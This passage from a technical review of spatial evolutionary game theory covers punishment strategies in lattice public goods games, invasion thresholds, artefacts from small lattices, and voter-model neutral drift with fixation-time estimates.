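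As the synergy factor fell, contributors declined and then disappeared. When it fell further, they returned as part of a cycle of defectors, non-punishers and punishers who contributed. A lower synergy factor favours defectors over non-punishers, but in this cycle the punishers benefited because they invaded the defectors. This benefit lasts only while all three strategies survive.

### Peer punishers among pool punishers

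Peer punishers can take the place of non-punishers in the cycle. In their 2011 comparison of the two kinds of punishment, Szolnoki and colleagues observed this with weak peer punishment at r = 2, a fine of 0.7 and a cost of 0.025. The cycle has three parts:

- Defectors beat peer punishers because the weak version does not punish them enough. Across a straight boundary, a defector pays total fines of about 1.2 to peer punishers, compared with 2.8 to pool punishers.
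- Peer punishers beat pool punishers because they pay nothing where there are no defectors.
- Pool punishers beat defectors because one of them is enough to impose the full fine in a group.

Pool punishers can invade defectors at these values, but peer punishers hinder the pool punishers by taking over ground they could have defended and then losing it to the defectors.

Non-punishers can form the same kind of cycle with pool punishers and defectors at these values. Szolnoki and colleagues let each cycle develop in its own part of an 800 × 800 lattice, then removed the barriers. The cycle with peer punishers invaded the one with non-punishers. Weak peer punishers can therefore displace non-punishers even though neither strategy can beat the defectors alone.

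Contributors did worse at a higher cost of 0.1. All four strategies coexisted at some fines, but raising the fine moderately led abruptly to full defection. At fines just below 0.978, a large enough block of pool punishers could still invade defectors. But Szolnoki and colleagues report that if a single peer punisher or non-punisher was inserted into this block, its descendants could eliminate the block, after which defectors took over the lattice.

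In the middle of the block, the newcomer earns 0.5 more than its neighbours. Under the copying rule, its strategy is e (about 2.7) times as likely to gain a site as to lose one. While surrounded only by pool punishers, its descendants die out by chance about 37 percent of the time and otherwise keep spreading. Defectors can then invade the areas these descendants have taken. The pool punishers cannot easily recover because they need a large block to advance.

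Szolnoki and colleagues call the defectors the *tertius gaudens*, the third party that profits from a conflict between two others. The defectors lose this advantage when the fine exceeds 0.978. Peer punishers still displace pool punishers, but they can now beat the defectors too, and they take over the lattice.

Adding a second kind of punisher did not help the defectors at r = 3.8. With weak peer punishment and a very low cost of 0.005, raising the fine first favoured peer punishers, then pool punishers, and then peer punishers again. At low fines, the two kinds formed separate islands among the defectors, and the kind that did better against defectors displaced the other indirectly. As the fine rose, the islands merged more often, so peer punishers could invade pool punishers directly. The defectors became rarer and eventually disappeared.

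### Antisocial punishers and their free-riders

Free-riding on punishment can also weaken the opponents of contributors. In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, Szolnoki and Perc (2017) simulated antisocial punishers, who contribute nothing and give up some of their own payoff to punish contributors. The punishing defectors in the alliances described earlier punish other defectors instead. The lattice also held peer punishers, non-punishing cooperators and ordinary defectors, and each of the four strategies started on a quarter of the sites.

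Both kinds of punisher had the same cost c and fine f, paying c/4 to take f/4 from each player they punished. At r = 3.8, antisocial punishers survived only in a small range of costs and fines. At a cost of 0.4, for example, peer punishers replaced non-punishing cooperators at a fine of 0.229 and eliminated all defectors at 0.361.

At r = 3.0, contributors cannot survive without punishment. When Szolnoki and Perc left only peer punishers and antisocial punishers on the lattice, the peer punishers lost at every cost and fine. The payoff rules suggest that this happens because the punishments cancel out. On a straight boundary, a player on either side has seven opponents across its five groups, counting repeats, so both lose 7f/4 in fines and 7c/4 in costs. At the corner of a step, both have ten opponents, so their losses are again equal. The peer punishers therefore face the same payoff difference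 as contributors in a game without punishment.

The peer punishers could win when ordinary defectors were present. In one run on an 800 × 800 lattice, with a fine of 0.8 and a cost of 0.36, both kinds of contributor declined quickly at first. A small colony of peer punishers survived among the ordinary defectors and then spread, with a thin layer of ordinary defectors remaining around it. By 6,000 Monte Carlo steps, only peer punishers were left.

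The layer works because ordinary defectors are second-order free-riders on antisocial punishment. Near contributors, punishing lowers the antisocial punishers' payoffs, while ordinary defectors get the same benefits without this loss and so invade them. Farther from any contributor, the two kinds of defector earn the same. On the other side of the layer, peer punishers invade the ordinary defectors, who are fined but do not punish back. The layer moves outwards and keeps the peer punishers away from the opponents they cannot beat.

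Szolnoki and Perc tested this explanation on a 200 × 200 lattice full of antisocial punishers, with a fine of 0.8 and a cost of 0.3. They inserted a large, unprotected block of peer punishers and a much smaller block surrounded by a thin layer of ordinary defectors. The large block shrank, while the small one grew and filled the lattice within 2,000 steps. This is strong evidence that the layer made the difference, because the unprotected block started out larger.

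The peer punishers' success also depends on punishment having a fairly high cost. Szolnoki and Perc measured invasion speeds at a fine of 0.8, with strips of ordinary defectors five sites wide separating the peer punishers from the antisocial punishers. A higher cost slowed the peer punishers' advance into the ordinary defectors but sped up the ordinary defectors' advance into the antisocial punishers. It could therefore help peer punishers overall, even though they bore the higher cost too.

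At low costs, the free-riders' advantage is too small for the peer punishers to win. At a fine of 0.52 and a cost of 0.065, antisocial punishers invaded peer punishers, peer punishers invaded ordinary defectors, and ordinary defectors invaded antisocial punishers, so all three survived in a cycle. In other low-cost cases, antisocial punishers took over. If the cost is too high relative to the fine, both kinds of contributor die out early and only defectors remain.

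### What separates helpful from harmful additions

The effect of an added strategy depends on which strategy it displaces and which one then displaces it. It harms contributors if it displaces punishers who can resist the defectors and then loses that ground to the defectors. It helps them if it displaces opponents the punishers cannot beat and then loses ground to the punishers.

Adding peer punishers can harm cooperation or be harmless, depending on the fine. Peer punishers displace pool punishers at fines just below and just above 0.978, but defectors then displace the peer punishers only below that value. At r = 3.0, adding ordinary defectors helps cooperation, because they displace antisocial punishers and then lose to peer punishers.

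Contests between pairs of strategies do not always reveal these effects. Ordinary defectors and antisocial punishers are equally successful when no contributors are nearby, so a simulation with only these two would miss any advantage one has near contributors. Adding a harmful strategy may also lead to a lasting cycle instead of full defection if the punishers can retake ground from the defectors. Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues (2014), in *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games*, therefore recommend comparing stable groups of strategies as well as individual ones. Each group should first have time to form in its own area, because a random mixture of the same strategies may behave differently.

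The punishing classes in the model of Chen and colleagues have less opportunity to harm one another. Where there are no defectors, none of them has an advantage like that of peer punishers over pool punishers. A milder class could still replace a stronger one along the boundary with defectors, because it loses less payoff by punishing. But at r = 3.5 and α = 0.42, a C5 punisher in a straight front row of its own class loses only about 2.0 this way, compared with 5.6 for the peer punisher at r = 2. Milder classes therefore have less to gain by punishing less, which may be one reason why C2 and C3 did not prevent C5 from eliminating the defectors.

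## How the starting mix and lattice size affect the outcome

While defectors are present, the same payoff rules can lead to different final states. In a well-mixed population, the starting share of contributors determines whether the population ends in full cooperation or full defection. On a lattice, the outcome also depends on how the contributors are arranged. A simulation on a small lattice can end in a state that would not last on a larger one.

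### The threshold in a well-mixed population

In 2014, Chen and colleagues calculated how many contributors a very large well-mixed population needs for cooperation to spread. Let f be the share of contributors, p the probability that each of them punishes, and n the group size. Three amounts separate the average payoffs of contributors and defectors:

- Contributing costs 1 and returns r/n to the contributor, a change of r/n − 1.
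- Each of the other n − 1 players in a defector's group punishes with probability pf. At least one of them does so with probability F = 1 − (1 − pf)^(n−1), so a defector pays αF on average.
- Punishers together pay as much as the defectors lose. There are (1 − f)/f defectors for every contributor, so a contributor pays αF(1 − f)/f on average.

A contributor's average lead over a defector is therefore

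r/n − 1 + α[1 − (1 − pf)^(n−1)](2f − 1)/f.

Contributors spread if this is positive and decline if it is negative. The last factor is positive only when contributors make up more than half of the population. Beyond that point, the lead grows with f, so there is at most one threshold. At r = 3.5, α = 0.42 and n = 5, the formula gives these values.

| Class | Share of contributors needed |
|---|---|
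| C5 | 77.9% |
| C4 | 78.6% |
| C3 | 81.1% |
| C2 | 88.2% |
| C1 and C0 | No share is enough |

C1 fails because it punishes too rarely. Even when almost everyone else belongs to C1, a defector pays the fine in only 59 percent of its games. It loses an average of about 0.25 per game, less than the 0.30 it gains by not contributing. At this fine, a class must punish more than 27 percent of the time to have a threshold.

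No strategy can punish more often than C5, and doing so would hardly lower the threshold. Even if every defector paid the fine in every game, contributors would still need to make up 77.8 percent of the population. Only a higher fine or a higher synergy factor could lower the threshold much further.

These thresholds do not explain which classes are strong on the lattice. C3 and C4 need almost the same share in a well-mixed population, but on the lattice C4 beats the defectors and C3 loses to them. In a well-mixed population, the standard mixture of six classes, in which contributors start with half of the sites, would always end in full defection.

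Other models of punishment in well-mixed populations also have two stable outcomes. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2024) studies pool punishers whose fund works only if a group has a minimum number of them. The fund also fines cooperators who do not pay into it. Full defection is always stable. If the fines are high enough, a population of pool punishers is stable too, but the population reaches that state only if it starts with many punishers. When punishers share the cost of the fund, they can take over from a wider range of starting mixes.

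### Why a small group can win on a lattice

On the lattice, C5 spread from 8 percent of the sites, about a tenth of the share it would need in a well-mixed population. Its 800 punishers were clustered, so they could form a majority locally.

However, the group must be large enough. The figures below give the lead of C5 punishers over the defectors they face when a square block of punishers is surrounded by defectors. They are calculated from the payoff rules at r = 3.5 and α = 0.42.

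| Size of the block | Lead at a corner | Lead in the middle of a side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | −10.46 | No such position |
| 2 × 2 | −3.74 | No such position |
| 3 × 3 | −1.99 | 0.64 |
| 5 × 5 or larger | −1.99 | 2.39 |

Punishers at the corners of a block earn less than the defectors they face, however large the block is. Punishers in the middle of a side earn more than the defectors they face once the block is at least three players wide. A small block is mostly corners, so it is likely to disappear, while a large block has the same four corners but much longer sides. The table does not give the exact size at which a block starts to grow, because the sides become uneven as soon as they move.

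Physicists call the growth of a new state from small patches nucleation. *Invasive advance of an advantageous mutation*, by O'Malley, Basham and colleagues, applies nucleation theory to a mutant that reproduces faster than the organisms around it. At a critical radius, a cluster of mutants is equally likely to grow or shrink at its edge. Smaller clusters tend to vanish and larger ones tend to spread.

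Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, measured how the size of the starting group affects survival in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which defecting always earns a higher payoff. They placed square blocks of cooperators, 3, 5 or 15 players wide, among defectors and ran each case 1,000 times. Cooperators could not invade at any block size when the ratio of the cost of cooperating to its benefit exceeded about 0.15. Below that value, larger blocks survived more often, and sufficiently large ones always did. At a ratio of 0.14, cooperators needed a cluster of about 60 players to survive.

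Fu and colleagues found that the size of the starting block made no difference in the snowdrift game, because a single cooperator could survive among defectors whenever a large group could. A lone C5 punisher cannot, so the critical size matters in the public goods game with punishment. Chen and colleagues did not measure this size for C5, but 800 players in a compact arrangement were enough in their run.

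*Spatial Invasion of Cooperation* (Langer, Nowak and Hauert, 2008) reports that successful invasions have two stages. Cooperators and defectors first settle into a local balance, and the cooperators then expand at a steady pace. A group's early gains or losses are therefore a poor guide to its later speed, as with the brief advance of C2 and C3 from their straight starting edges.

A lattice can turn a contest with two stable outcomes into one with a clear winner. *Durrett-Levin spatial model of allelopathy* (2023) describes this for two competing species, one of which produces a toxin that harms the other. The well-mixed version has two stable outcomes, but in the spatial version the stronger species wins even if it starts out rare. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) proposes that in spatial games the winner is the strategy whose front advances when the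 two meet. This rule rested on analogy and simulation, and the paper lists proving it as perhaps the most important open problem in its field.

### Random and prepared starts

Simulations can begin from a random start, where each site gets a randomly chosen strategy. They can also begin from a prepared start, where the researchers place the strategies in chosen areas, such as stripes or blocks.

A random start rarely contains large groups of one strategy. In the standard six-class mixture, C5 holds one site in twelve, so the chance that a given 2 × 2 square is all C5 is 1 in 20,736. A 120 × 120 lattice would have fewer than one such square on average, and a 600 × 600 lattice would have about 17. A 3 × 3 square of C5 would be extremely unlikely on either. Larger groups of C5 must therefore form by copying during the first few steps, while defectors are exploiting the scattered contributors.

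Scattered cooperators can fail even if a compact group would succeed. *Effect of Initial Fraction of Cooperators on Cooperative Behavior* reports sets of 100 runs of a prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice. When cooperators started on less than about 15 percent of the sites, most runs ended in full defection, although a few reached a lasting mix of cooperators and defectors. When they started on more, every run reached such a mix.

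A strong group is more likely to form somewhere on a larger lattice. In the model of *How Wealth Accumulation Can Promote Cooperation*, cooperation depends on a protective cluster being present by chance at the start. If players have more neighbours, this cluster must be larger, so it is likely to occur only on a larger lattice.

Lattice size also affects how predictable the invasion is. In the simulations of O'Malley and colleagues, a single cluster usually took over a small lattice, and the time until it appeared varied widely from run to run. On a large lattice, many clusters grew at once and the invasion took nearly the same time in every run. This matters for which strategy dies out first. C5 needs longer to cross a larger lattice if it grows from one block, but if it grows from many random clusters, the time depends on the distance between them, which need not increase with lattice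 size.

With only two strategies, the starting layout often affects only how the system reaches its final state. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2026) reports that two different layouts led to the same final state in each of four games between cooperators and defectors, and that lattice size made no difference either. In *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026), however, the share of cooperators at the start determines which small local patterns are common, and these patterns determine where behaviour changes from stable to unstable.

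### How a small lattice can give the wrong answer

According to Perc and colleagues, a random start does not give every strategy the same chance when there are three or more strategies, although researchers often use one for that purpose. A random start gives each strategy about the same amount of space, but some strategies can survive only in combination with others. These combinations take time to form, some much longer than others. On a small lattice, one of the necessary strategies may die out before the combination forms.

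In their 2011 simulations of pool punishment, Szolnoki and colleagues used r = 2, a cost of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79. Each site was equally likely to start with a pool punisher, a non-punishing cooperator or a defector. On a lattice with 390 sites on a side, only pool punishers were left after 1,000 Monte Carlo steps.

When a lattice of the same size started with large uniform areas of the three strategies, all three survived in a rock-paper-scissors cycle. When the two final states were placed side by side to test which was stable, the cycle took over the pool punishers' territory within 1,600 steps.

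The first result was therefore an artefact of the small lattice. The non-punishing cooperators must have died out before they could displace the pool punishers. From a random start, the cycle appears reliably only if the lattice has more than 1,500 sites on a side, which means at least 15 times as many players as on the small lattice.

Adding a fourth strategy made the problem worse. With weak peer punishers also present and a fine of 0.78, Szolnoki and colleagues ran random starts on lattices 5,000 sites on a side. Most runs ended with only defectors or only pool punishers, and very few reached the cycle. At some other values, even 7,200 sites on a side were not enough. Repeating a simulation many times would not have revealed the mistake, because most runs ended in the wrong state.

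### Letting partial solutions compete

The remedy is to let each possible combination of strategies form separately before it meets the others. Perc and colleagues call a stable state containing only some of the strategies a subsystem solution. Such a state is also a possible final state of the full game, because a missing strategy cannot return by imitation. Three strategies give seven combinations, and six classes plus defectors give 127, though many are not stable.

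The test has four steps:

1. Divide the lattice into large areas and place only the strategies of one combination in each.
2. Prevent copying across the borders until the shares and patterns in every area have settled.
3. Open the borders.
4. Observe which combination expands into the others.

Perc and colleagues illustrate the test with a public goods game in which some players tolerate a limited number of defectors. One half of a 2,400 × 2,400 lattice held a combination of three strategies, and the other half held a combination of four. The border between them opened after 20,000 steps. The three-strategy combination won at r = 2.80, and the four-strategy combination won at r = 2.81. Both combinations were stable on their own at either value and looked much the same before the border opened.

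The test can also save computing time. Szolnoki and colleagues confirmed the cycle with pool punishers on a lattice of only 1,200 sites on a side. They let the cycle develop, replaced half of the lattice with peer punishers, and watched the cycle recover. But each area must still be large enough to sustain its own combination of strategies. In a cycle, the strategies' shares can swing so widely that one strategy can die out by chance in a small area.

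Szolnoki and Chen add a further check, that different starts containing all the strategies should lead to the same stable state. Lee and colleagues compared starts in this way for their two types of punisher, using lattices with 1,200 sites on a side and 30 runs for each fine. They used random starts, starts in uniform blocks, and random starts with rare mutations, in which a player switched strategy by chance once in a million updates. Starting from blocks lowered one of their critical fines from 0.54 to 0.51, but adding mutations to a random start left it at 0.54.

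Lee and colleagues trusted the random starts more because mutations did not change the result. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because mutations change one player at a time, and a single punisher among defectors is far below the critical size. A direct test would set the fine between 0.51 and 0.54 and check whether a large block of the contributors that survived in the block runs could invade defectors. If it could, the lower threshold would be the correct one for a very large lattice.

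### Starting conditions in the runs with C2, C3 and C5

The four runs pictured by Chen and colleagues started from prepared arrangements on lattices of 100 × 100 players. These runs covered C5 alone, C3 alone, C3 with C5, and C2 with C5. The comparison of invasion speeds also started from compact areas. The six-class runs started from random arrangements on larger lattices, 120 to 600 sites on a side.

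The prepared starts make the first two results more convincing. C5 won although it began with very few sites. C3 began with most of the sites and still lost, so too small a starting group cannot explain its defeat. Both results also agree with the single-class results that Chen and colleagues report over a range of fines.

The six-class runs also support C3's survival, but the direct contrast between C3 and C2 beside C5 is less certain because it comes from one kind of arrangement. The simple calculation of the race suggests that the arrangement matters. In that example, even the block that retreated faster would have survived if it had been more than 50 sites wide. C2 might survive beside C5 if it started in a wide enough area, and C3 might die out if it started in narrow strips.

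Lattice size could matter in the same way. Suppose C2 had a 2 percent chance of surviving in each area of 100 × 100 sites, independently of the other areas. It would almost always die out on a lattice of that size. A 600 × 600 lattice would contain 36 such areas, and C2 would survive in at least one of them in about half of the runs. These numbers are invented, but a class that seems to die out on a small lattice could keep a small share of a large one in this way.

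The test between partial solutions would be most useful at r = 4.0 and α = 0.2, where only C3 and the defectors survive. Each class could first settle with defectors in its own area. If C3 is the most effective class, its mixture with defectors should then spread into all the other areas.

At r = 3.5 and α = 0.42, this test could confirm that a block of C3 and C5 beats the defectors, but not that C3 survives the contest. Once the defectors are gone, all contributors earn the same, so no mixture of C3 and C5 has an advantage over any other, and how much C3 remains depends on what happened before.

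A better test would therefore repeat the C3 and C5 runs and the C2 and C5 runs from both random and prepared starts, on lattices of increasing size. Each run should record the shares when the last defector disappears, before chance changes them further. In the prepared starts, varying the width of the weak class's area would show how much space C2 and C3 each need to survive. If C2 needs much more space than C3 in every arrangement, the difference in their invasion speeds is the likely reason. If C2 survives about as often as C3 from random starts on large lattices, the contrast in the pictured runs comes mainly from their layout and size.

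## Random drift among cooperators after defectors vanish

Once C5 has eliminated the defectors at r = 3.5 and α = 0.42, only neutral drift determines whether C3 or C5 takes over the lattice. The takeover can require tens of thousands of Monte Carlo steps on a small lattice and millions on a large one.

### Why copying becomes a coin toss

Without defectors, nobody pays a fine or a punishment cost, so every class from C0 to C5 earns the same 5r − 5.

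The probability of copying is then one half whenever a player compares itself with a neighbour of another class, regardless of r, α and the noise κ.

The drift depends on this treatment of ties. If players copied only neighbours who earned strictly more, nobody would switch again, and the patches of C3 and C5 would stay where they were.

### The voter model

Random copying of this kind is the voter model. In *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, Redner (2018) describes a network with a voter at each site, who holds one of two opinions. At each update, a randomly chosen voter adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Neither opinion has an advantage, and a finite population always ends in agreement.

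Cox and Durrett (2002), in *The Stepping Stone Model*, trace the voter model to the geneticist Motoo Kimura, who introduced a version in 1953 to study how gene variants spread between neighbouring colonies. Probabilists rediscovered it in the 1970s and gave it its current name.

On the lattice without defectors, the classes take the place of opinions in the voter model. The only difference from the voter model is that a contributor copies the neighbour it draws half of the time, whereas a voter always does. This halves the pace of copying without favouring any class, so the same changes take twice as many Monte Carlo steps.

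### Each class's chance of winning

Suppose that only C3 and C5 are left among N players, and consider two neighbours from different classes. In a single update, the C5 player copies this C3 neighbour with probability

(1/N) × (1/4) × (1/2) = 1/(8N).

The probability that a C5 player copies a neighbouring C3 player is the product of three probabilities: that the simulation draws the C5 player, that it then draws this particular neighbour, and that the coin toss leads to copying. The probability that the C3 player copies the C5 player is the same. C3 is therefore as likely to gain a site as to lose one wherever the classes meet, so its expected share stays constant however the patches are arranged.

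The share in any one run does not stay constant. It wanders until it reaches 0 or 1, after which it cannot change. If C3 ends at 1 with probability P and at 0 otherwise, its expected final share is

P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P.

Since the expected share has not changed, P equals C3's share when the drift began. The argument also works with more than two classes, because one can treat all the others as a single class.

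If C3 holds 45 percent of the lattice and C5 holds 55 percent when the last defector dies, about 45 of 100 runs from that point will end with C3 everywhere. The number will lie between 35 and 55 in about 19 out of 20 sets of 100 runs.

Tracing strategies backwards gives the same answer. Each player has either kept its class since the drift began or copied it from a neighbour, who may have copied it from another. Once all these chains of copying lead back to one player, the whole lattice has that player's class. All sites are equivalent, so every player is equally likely to be this common source, and a class that starts with 45 percent of the players has a 45 percent chance of including it. By the same reasoning, a single non-punisher among 99 punishers had a 1 in 100 chance of taking over in the well-mixed model of Hauert and colleagues.

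The rule holds only if every player has the same number of neighbours. In one of Redner's examples, a voter at the centre of a star-shaped network disagrees with all the others, who are connected only to that voter. The central voter's opinion wins half of the time, however many others there are. Players must also be equally willing to switch, because voters who rarely change their minds have more influence on the outcome than other voters.

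A player's chance of switching must also be proportional to the number of neighbours who differ from it. Drawing one neighbour at random ensures this. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2012), in *Universal and non-universal features of the generalized voter class for ordering dynamics*, simulated two-dimensional models without this proportionality. When the two opinions started with unequal shares, an opinion's chance of winning did not equal its starting share, mainly because the average shares shifted early in the runs.

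### Which share counts

Selection acts until the last defector is gone, so a class's chance of winning cannot be calculated from its starting share alone. In the six-class runs, each class starts with a sixth of the contributors and would win a sixth of the runs if there were no defectors and copying were neutral from the beginning. In the pictured run with C2 and C5, C2 died out before the defectors did, which left it no chance of winning.

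Chen and colleagues write that a class's chance is proportional to its "initial portion" when the defectors die out and the drift starts, which may be thousands of steps into the run.

C3's share when defectors vanish can also differ from run to run. Suppose C3 holds 30 percent in half the runs and 60 percent in the other half. Its overall chance of winning is then the average, 45 percent. Selection and drift both contribute to this result, but only selection can change the average.

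### Why the patches merge slowly

In many physical systems, patches grow because their boundaries behave as if under tension, which flattens bumps and makes small patches surrounded by another state shrink and vanish. The voter model has no such tension. A single C3 player among C5 players is as likely to pass its class to one of its four neighbours as to lose it, so being surrounded does not put it at a disadvantage.

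*Critical Coarsening without Surface Tension* (Dornic, Chaté and colleagues, 2001) illustrated the difference by placing a large round patch of one opinion inside another in the voter model. The patch's edge grew more and more ragged until the irregularities were about as wide as the patch's original radius, and the patch slowly disintegrated rather than shrinking steadily. From a random start, the model produces clusters of every size from a single site to about √t sites across after t steps.

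One measure of progress is the proportion of neighbouring pairs that disagree. For two opinions with equal shares, mixed at random on a very large square lattice, Dornic and colleagues give a formula whose leading term is

π / (2 ln t).

This proportion is about 34 percent after 100 steps, 17 percent after 10,000 and 9 percent after 100 million. With tension, it would fall as 1/√t, so quadrupling the number of steps would halve it. The coin toss doubles all the voter-model times, but a lattice of the size used in punishment studies still becomes uniform long before 100 million steps.

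How mixed the population looks also depends on how much of it one examines. Chen and colleagues base their statement about drift on *Diffusive Clustering in the Two Dimensional Voter Model*, in which Cox and Griffeath (1986) studied the share of one opinion inside square boxes. They proved that, after a long time, this share varies with the size of the box much as the frequency of a neutral gene varies over generations. Small boxes are often almost uniform even when both opinions remain common on the whole lattice.

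Tartaglia, Cugliandolo and Picco (2015), in *Percolation and coarsening in the bidimensional voter model*, found two stages in simulations on a square lattice. The clusters first came to resemble those that form when sites are filled at random until a cluster can just span the lattice. The population moved towards full agreement only after that.

### How long fixation takes

On a square lattice, the time to fixation grows as N ln N because of how the lines of copying lead back to a common source. Traced backwards in time, each line moves from site to site as a random walk, and two lines merge when they meet. A random walk in two dimensions keeps returning to sites it has already visited, so two walks take longer to meet, by a factor that grows with ln N.

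Cox worked out these times in *Coalescing random walks and voter model consensus times on the torus* (1989). A torus is a lattice whose opposite edges join, as they do in the model of Chen and colleagues. For a square torus with N sites, the average time until two lines from random sites meet approaches

N ln N / (2π)

as N grows. Beltrán, Chavez and Landim (2018), in *From Coalescing Random Walks on a Torus to Kingman's Coalescent*, restate Cox's result for the lines from all N sites. If the average meeting time is the unit, the wait while n lines remain approaches an exponential random time with a mean of 2/(n(n − 1)). These means add up to 2, and the last merger, between the final two lines, accounts for half of the total.

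The lattice can become uniform before all the lines have merged, because players with different sources may belong to the same class. Chen, Choi and Cox (2013), in *On the convergence of densities of finite voter models*, give general conditions under which the shares of two opinions behave as they would in a well-mixed population, except that the clock runs at a different speed. The square torus meets these conditions. For a well-mixed population, Redner derives an average time to agreement of

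N[−s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)],

where s is the starting share of one opinion. The corresponding meeting time is N/2. Replacing it with Cox's value multiplies the result by (ln N)/π. The coin toss then doubles it, since the meeting time in the formulas of Cox and Durrett is inversely proportional to the rate of movement. The average number of Monte Carlo steps to fixation is therefore about

(2/π) N ln N [−s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)].

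The next table applies this to a lattice with 45 percent C3 and 55 percent C5. The last column gives the average time until all players share one source, which is an upper limit on the average time for any number of classes.

| Sites on a side | Players | Average steps with 45% C3 and 55% C5 | Average steps to a common source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 59,000 |
| 120 | 14,400 | 60,000 | 88,000 |
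| 400 | 160,000 | 840,000 | 1.2 million |
| 600 | 360,000 | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |

These are estimates, because the constant is exact only in the limit of very large lattices. The theorem also assumes that the two classes start in a random mixture, whereas C3 and C5 are already in patches when the defectors die out. The classes meet in fewer places when the patches are large, which probably delays fixation somewhat. The arrangement does not affect either class's chance of taking over.

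On a lattice of 160,000 players, (ln N)/π is about 3.8, so fixation takes roughly four times as long as in a well-mixed population of the same size. The number of players affects fixation time far more than the lattice structure does. The same formula gives about 200 steps for a 10 × 10 lattice with two equal classes to become uniform, although the formula is less accurate at that size. This fits the observation by Helbing and colleagues in *Punish, but not too hard* that punishers and non-punishers separate quickly on small islands among the defectors.

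### The runs of ten million steps

In their work on moral and double moral standards, Helbing and colleagues simulated up to ten million steps on a 400 × 400 lattice. They explain that once the defectors are gone, peer punishers spread extremely slowly against non-punishing cooperators, because the two strategies earn the same payoff and their competition follows the voter model.

Under neutral drift, fewer than one run in a million would still have both classes after ten million steps, which is about twelve times the average of 840,000 in the table. This is because, in the later stages, the chance that both classes survive falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every 610,000 steps, the average time for the last two lines to merge.

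The longest runs may therefore have had another cause. Helbing and colleagues also report needing up to ten million steps when the fine was close to the boundary between peer punishers taking over and some defectors surviving. Defectors probably decline very slowly there, so the drift starts late or never.

Helbing and colleagues write that peer punishers win because they are in the majority when the defectors disappear. Under neutral drift, however, a majority only makes victory more likely. If peer punishers held 90 percent of the lattice at that point, the non-punishing cooperators would still win about one run in ten. Peer punishers are nearly certain to win only if their majority is overwhelming, or if rare mutations bring back defectors, so that the drift is no longer neutral.

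### How to read published shares

Two different outcomes can produce the same final share in a graph. At r = 4.0 and α = 0.2, C3 and the defectors coexist, and their shares settle at steady values within each run. At r = 3.5 and fines of 0.42 or more, several contributor classes have positive shares although no defectors remain, but such a mixture cannot last on a finite lattice.

When runs ended with only one class left, Chen and colleagues averaged the outcomes of 20 to 100 runs, so a class's share in the graph is an estimate of its chance of winning.

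If a class's true chance of winning is 45 percent, an estimate from 20 runs has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and an estimate from 100 runs has one of about 5. Small differences between two classes, or small bumps in a curve, may therefore be due to chance. The total share of contributors is unaffected, since it is 100 percent whichever class wins.

Because the expected share stays constant during the drift, researchers could also stop each run when the last defector disappears and average the shares at that point. This would estimate the same quantity with less scatter, since each run would contribute an actual share instead of 0 or 1. Stopping early would also avoid the long wait for fixation.

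Stopping the runs when the defectors disappear would show how reliably C3 survives them, which can't be determined from the final outcomes. C3 could hold about 45 percent of the lattice at that point in every run, or it could hold 90 percent in half of the runs and die out before the defectors in the other half. In both cases, its average share is 45 percent and it goes on to win 45 percent of the runs.

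Conversely, a single long run can make a temporary mixture look permanent. On a 600 × 600 lattice, 10,000 steps of neutral drift would typically change C3's share by only a few percentage points. Even a million steps, the longest time Chen and colleagues report, is half the average fixation time for the 45 to 55 mixture. The runs that reached a single class therefore probably used smaller lattices or had one class far ahead when the defectors disappeared.

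### Why pool punishers do not drift neutrally

Pool punishers pay a cost c in each of their five groups even without defectors, so they earn 5c less than non-punishing cooperators. Szolnoki and colleagues point out that pool punishers therefore always die out eventually when only these two strategies remain, whereas peer punishers and non-punishers follow the voter model.

The bias in each comparison can be very small. At c = 0.01, the payoff difference is 0.05, so a pool punisher that compares itself with a non-punisher copies it with a probability of 52.5 percent. Szolnoki and colleagues observed that non-punishers advance very slowly at low costs and that the boundaries stay irregular, much as in the voter model.

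However, a small bias decides the outcome when it acts in every comparison. At κ = 0.5, non-punishers are e^(10c) times as likely to gain a site from pool punishers as to lose one to them. Their number then changes like the capital of a gambler with slightly favourable odds. If i of the N players are non-punishers, the standard formula for such a gambler gives their chance of taking over as

(1 − e^(−10ci)) / (1 − e^(−10cN)).

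As c approaches zero, this probability approaches i/N, the neutral result. At c = 0.01, 100 non-punishers on a 400 × 400 lattice win more than 99.99 percent of the time, compared with about once in 1,600 runs under neutral drift.

On a lattice of this size, even a cost of one millionth of a contribution would raise the non-punishers' chance of winning from 50 to about 69 percent if both strategies started with half of the sites. The pool punishers' share after the defectors vanish therefore can't be used as their chance of winning, although it can for the punishing classes of Chen and colleagues.

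## What happens when defectors return

Neutral drift ends with one class of contributors on the whole lattice. Under the rules of Chen and colleagues, this state lasts forever because players can only copy strategies that still exist. But if players occasionally switch to a random strategy, which is called mutation, new defectors can appear at any time. Whether cooperation survives them depends on which class takes over the lattice and whether the defectors appear before or after it does.

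### Evolutionary and neutral stability

Game theorists have exact terms for how well a strategy resists newcomers, and García and van Veelen (2018) describe the main ones in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it outperforms any other strategy that only a small share of the population uses. It is neutrally stable if it does at least as well as any such newcomer.

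In a two-player game, the definitions compare the current strategy, S, with a newcomer, T. For S to be evolutionarily stable, no T may earn more against S than S earns against itself. If some T earns the same against S as S does, S must earn more against T than T earns against itself. Neutral stability also allows a tie in this second comparison.

Selection cannot directly remove a neutrally stable strategy, but an equally successful strategy can drift into the population and make it vulnerable to a third. Matthijs van Veelen calls this an indirect invasion, and in *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012) he defined a stricter kind of stability that rules it out.

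García and van Veelen give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat players cooperate in the first round and then copy their opponent's previous move. If the game is likely to last long enough, players who always defect cannot invade them. Players who always cooperate earn the same as tit-for-tat players, so their numbers can grow by drift. Once these cooperators are common enough, defectors can invade by exploiting them.

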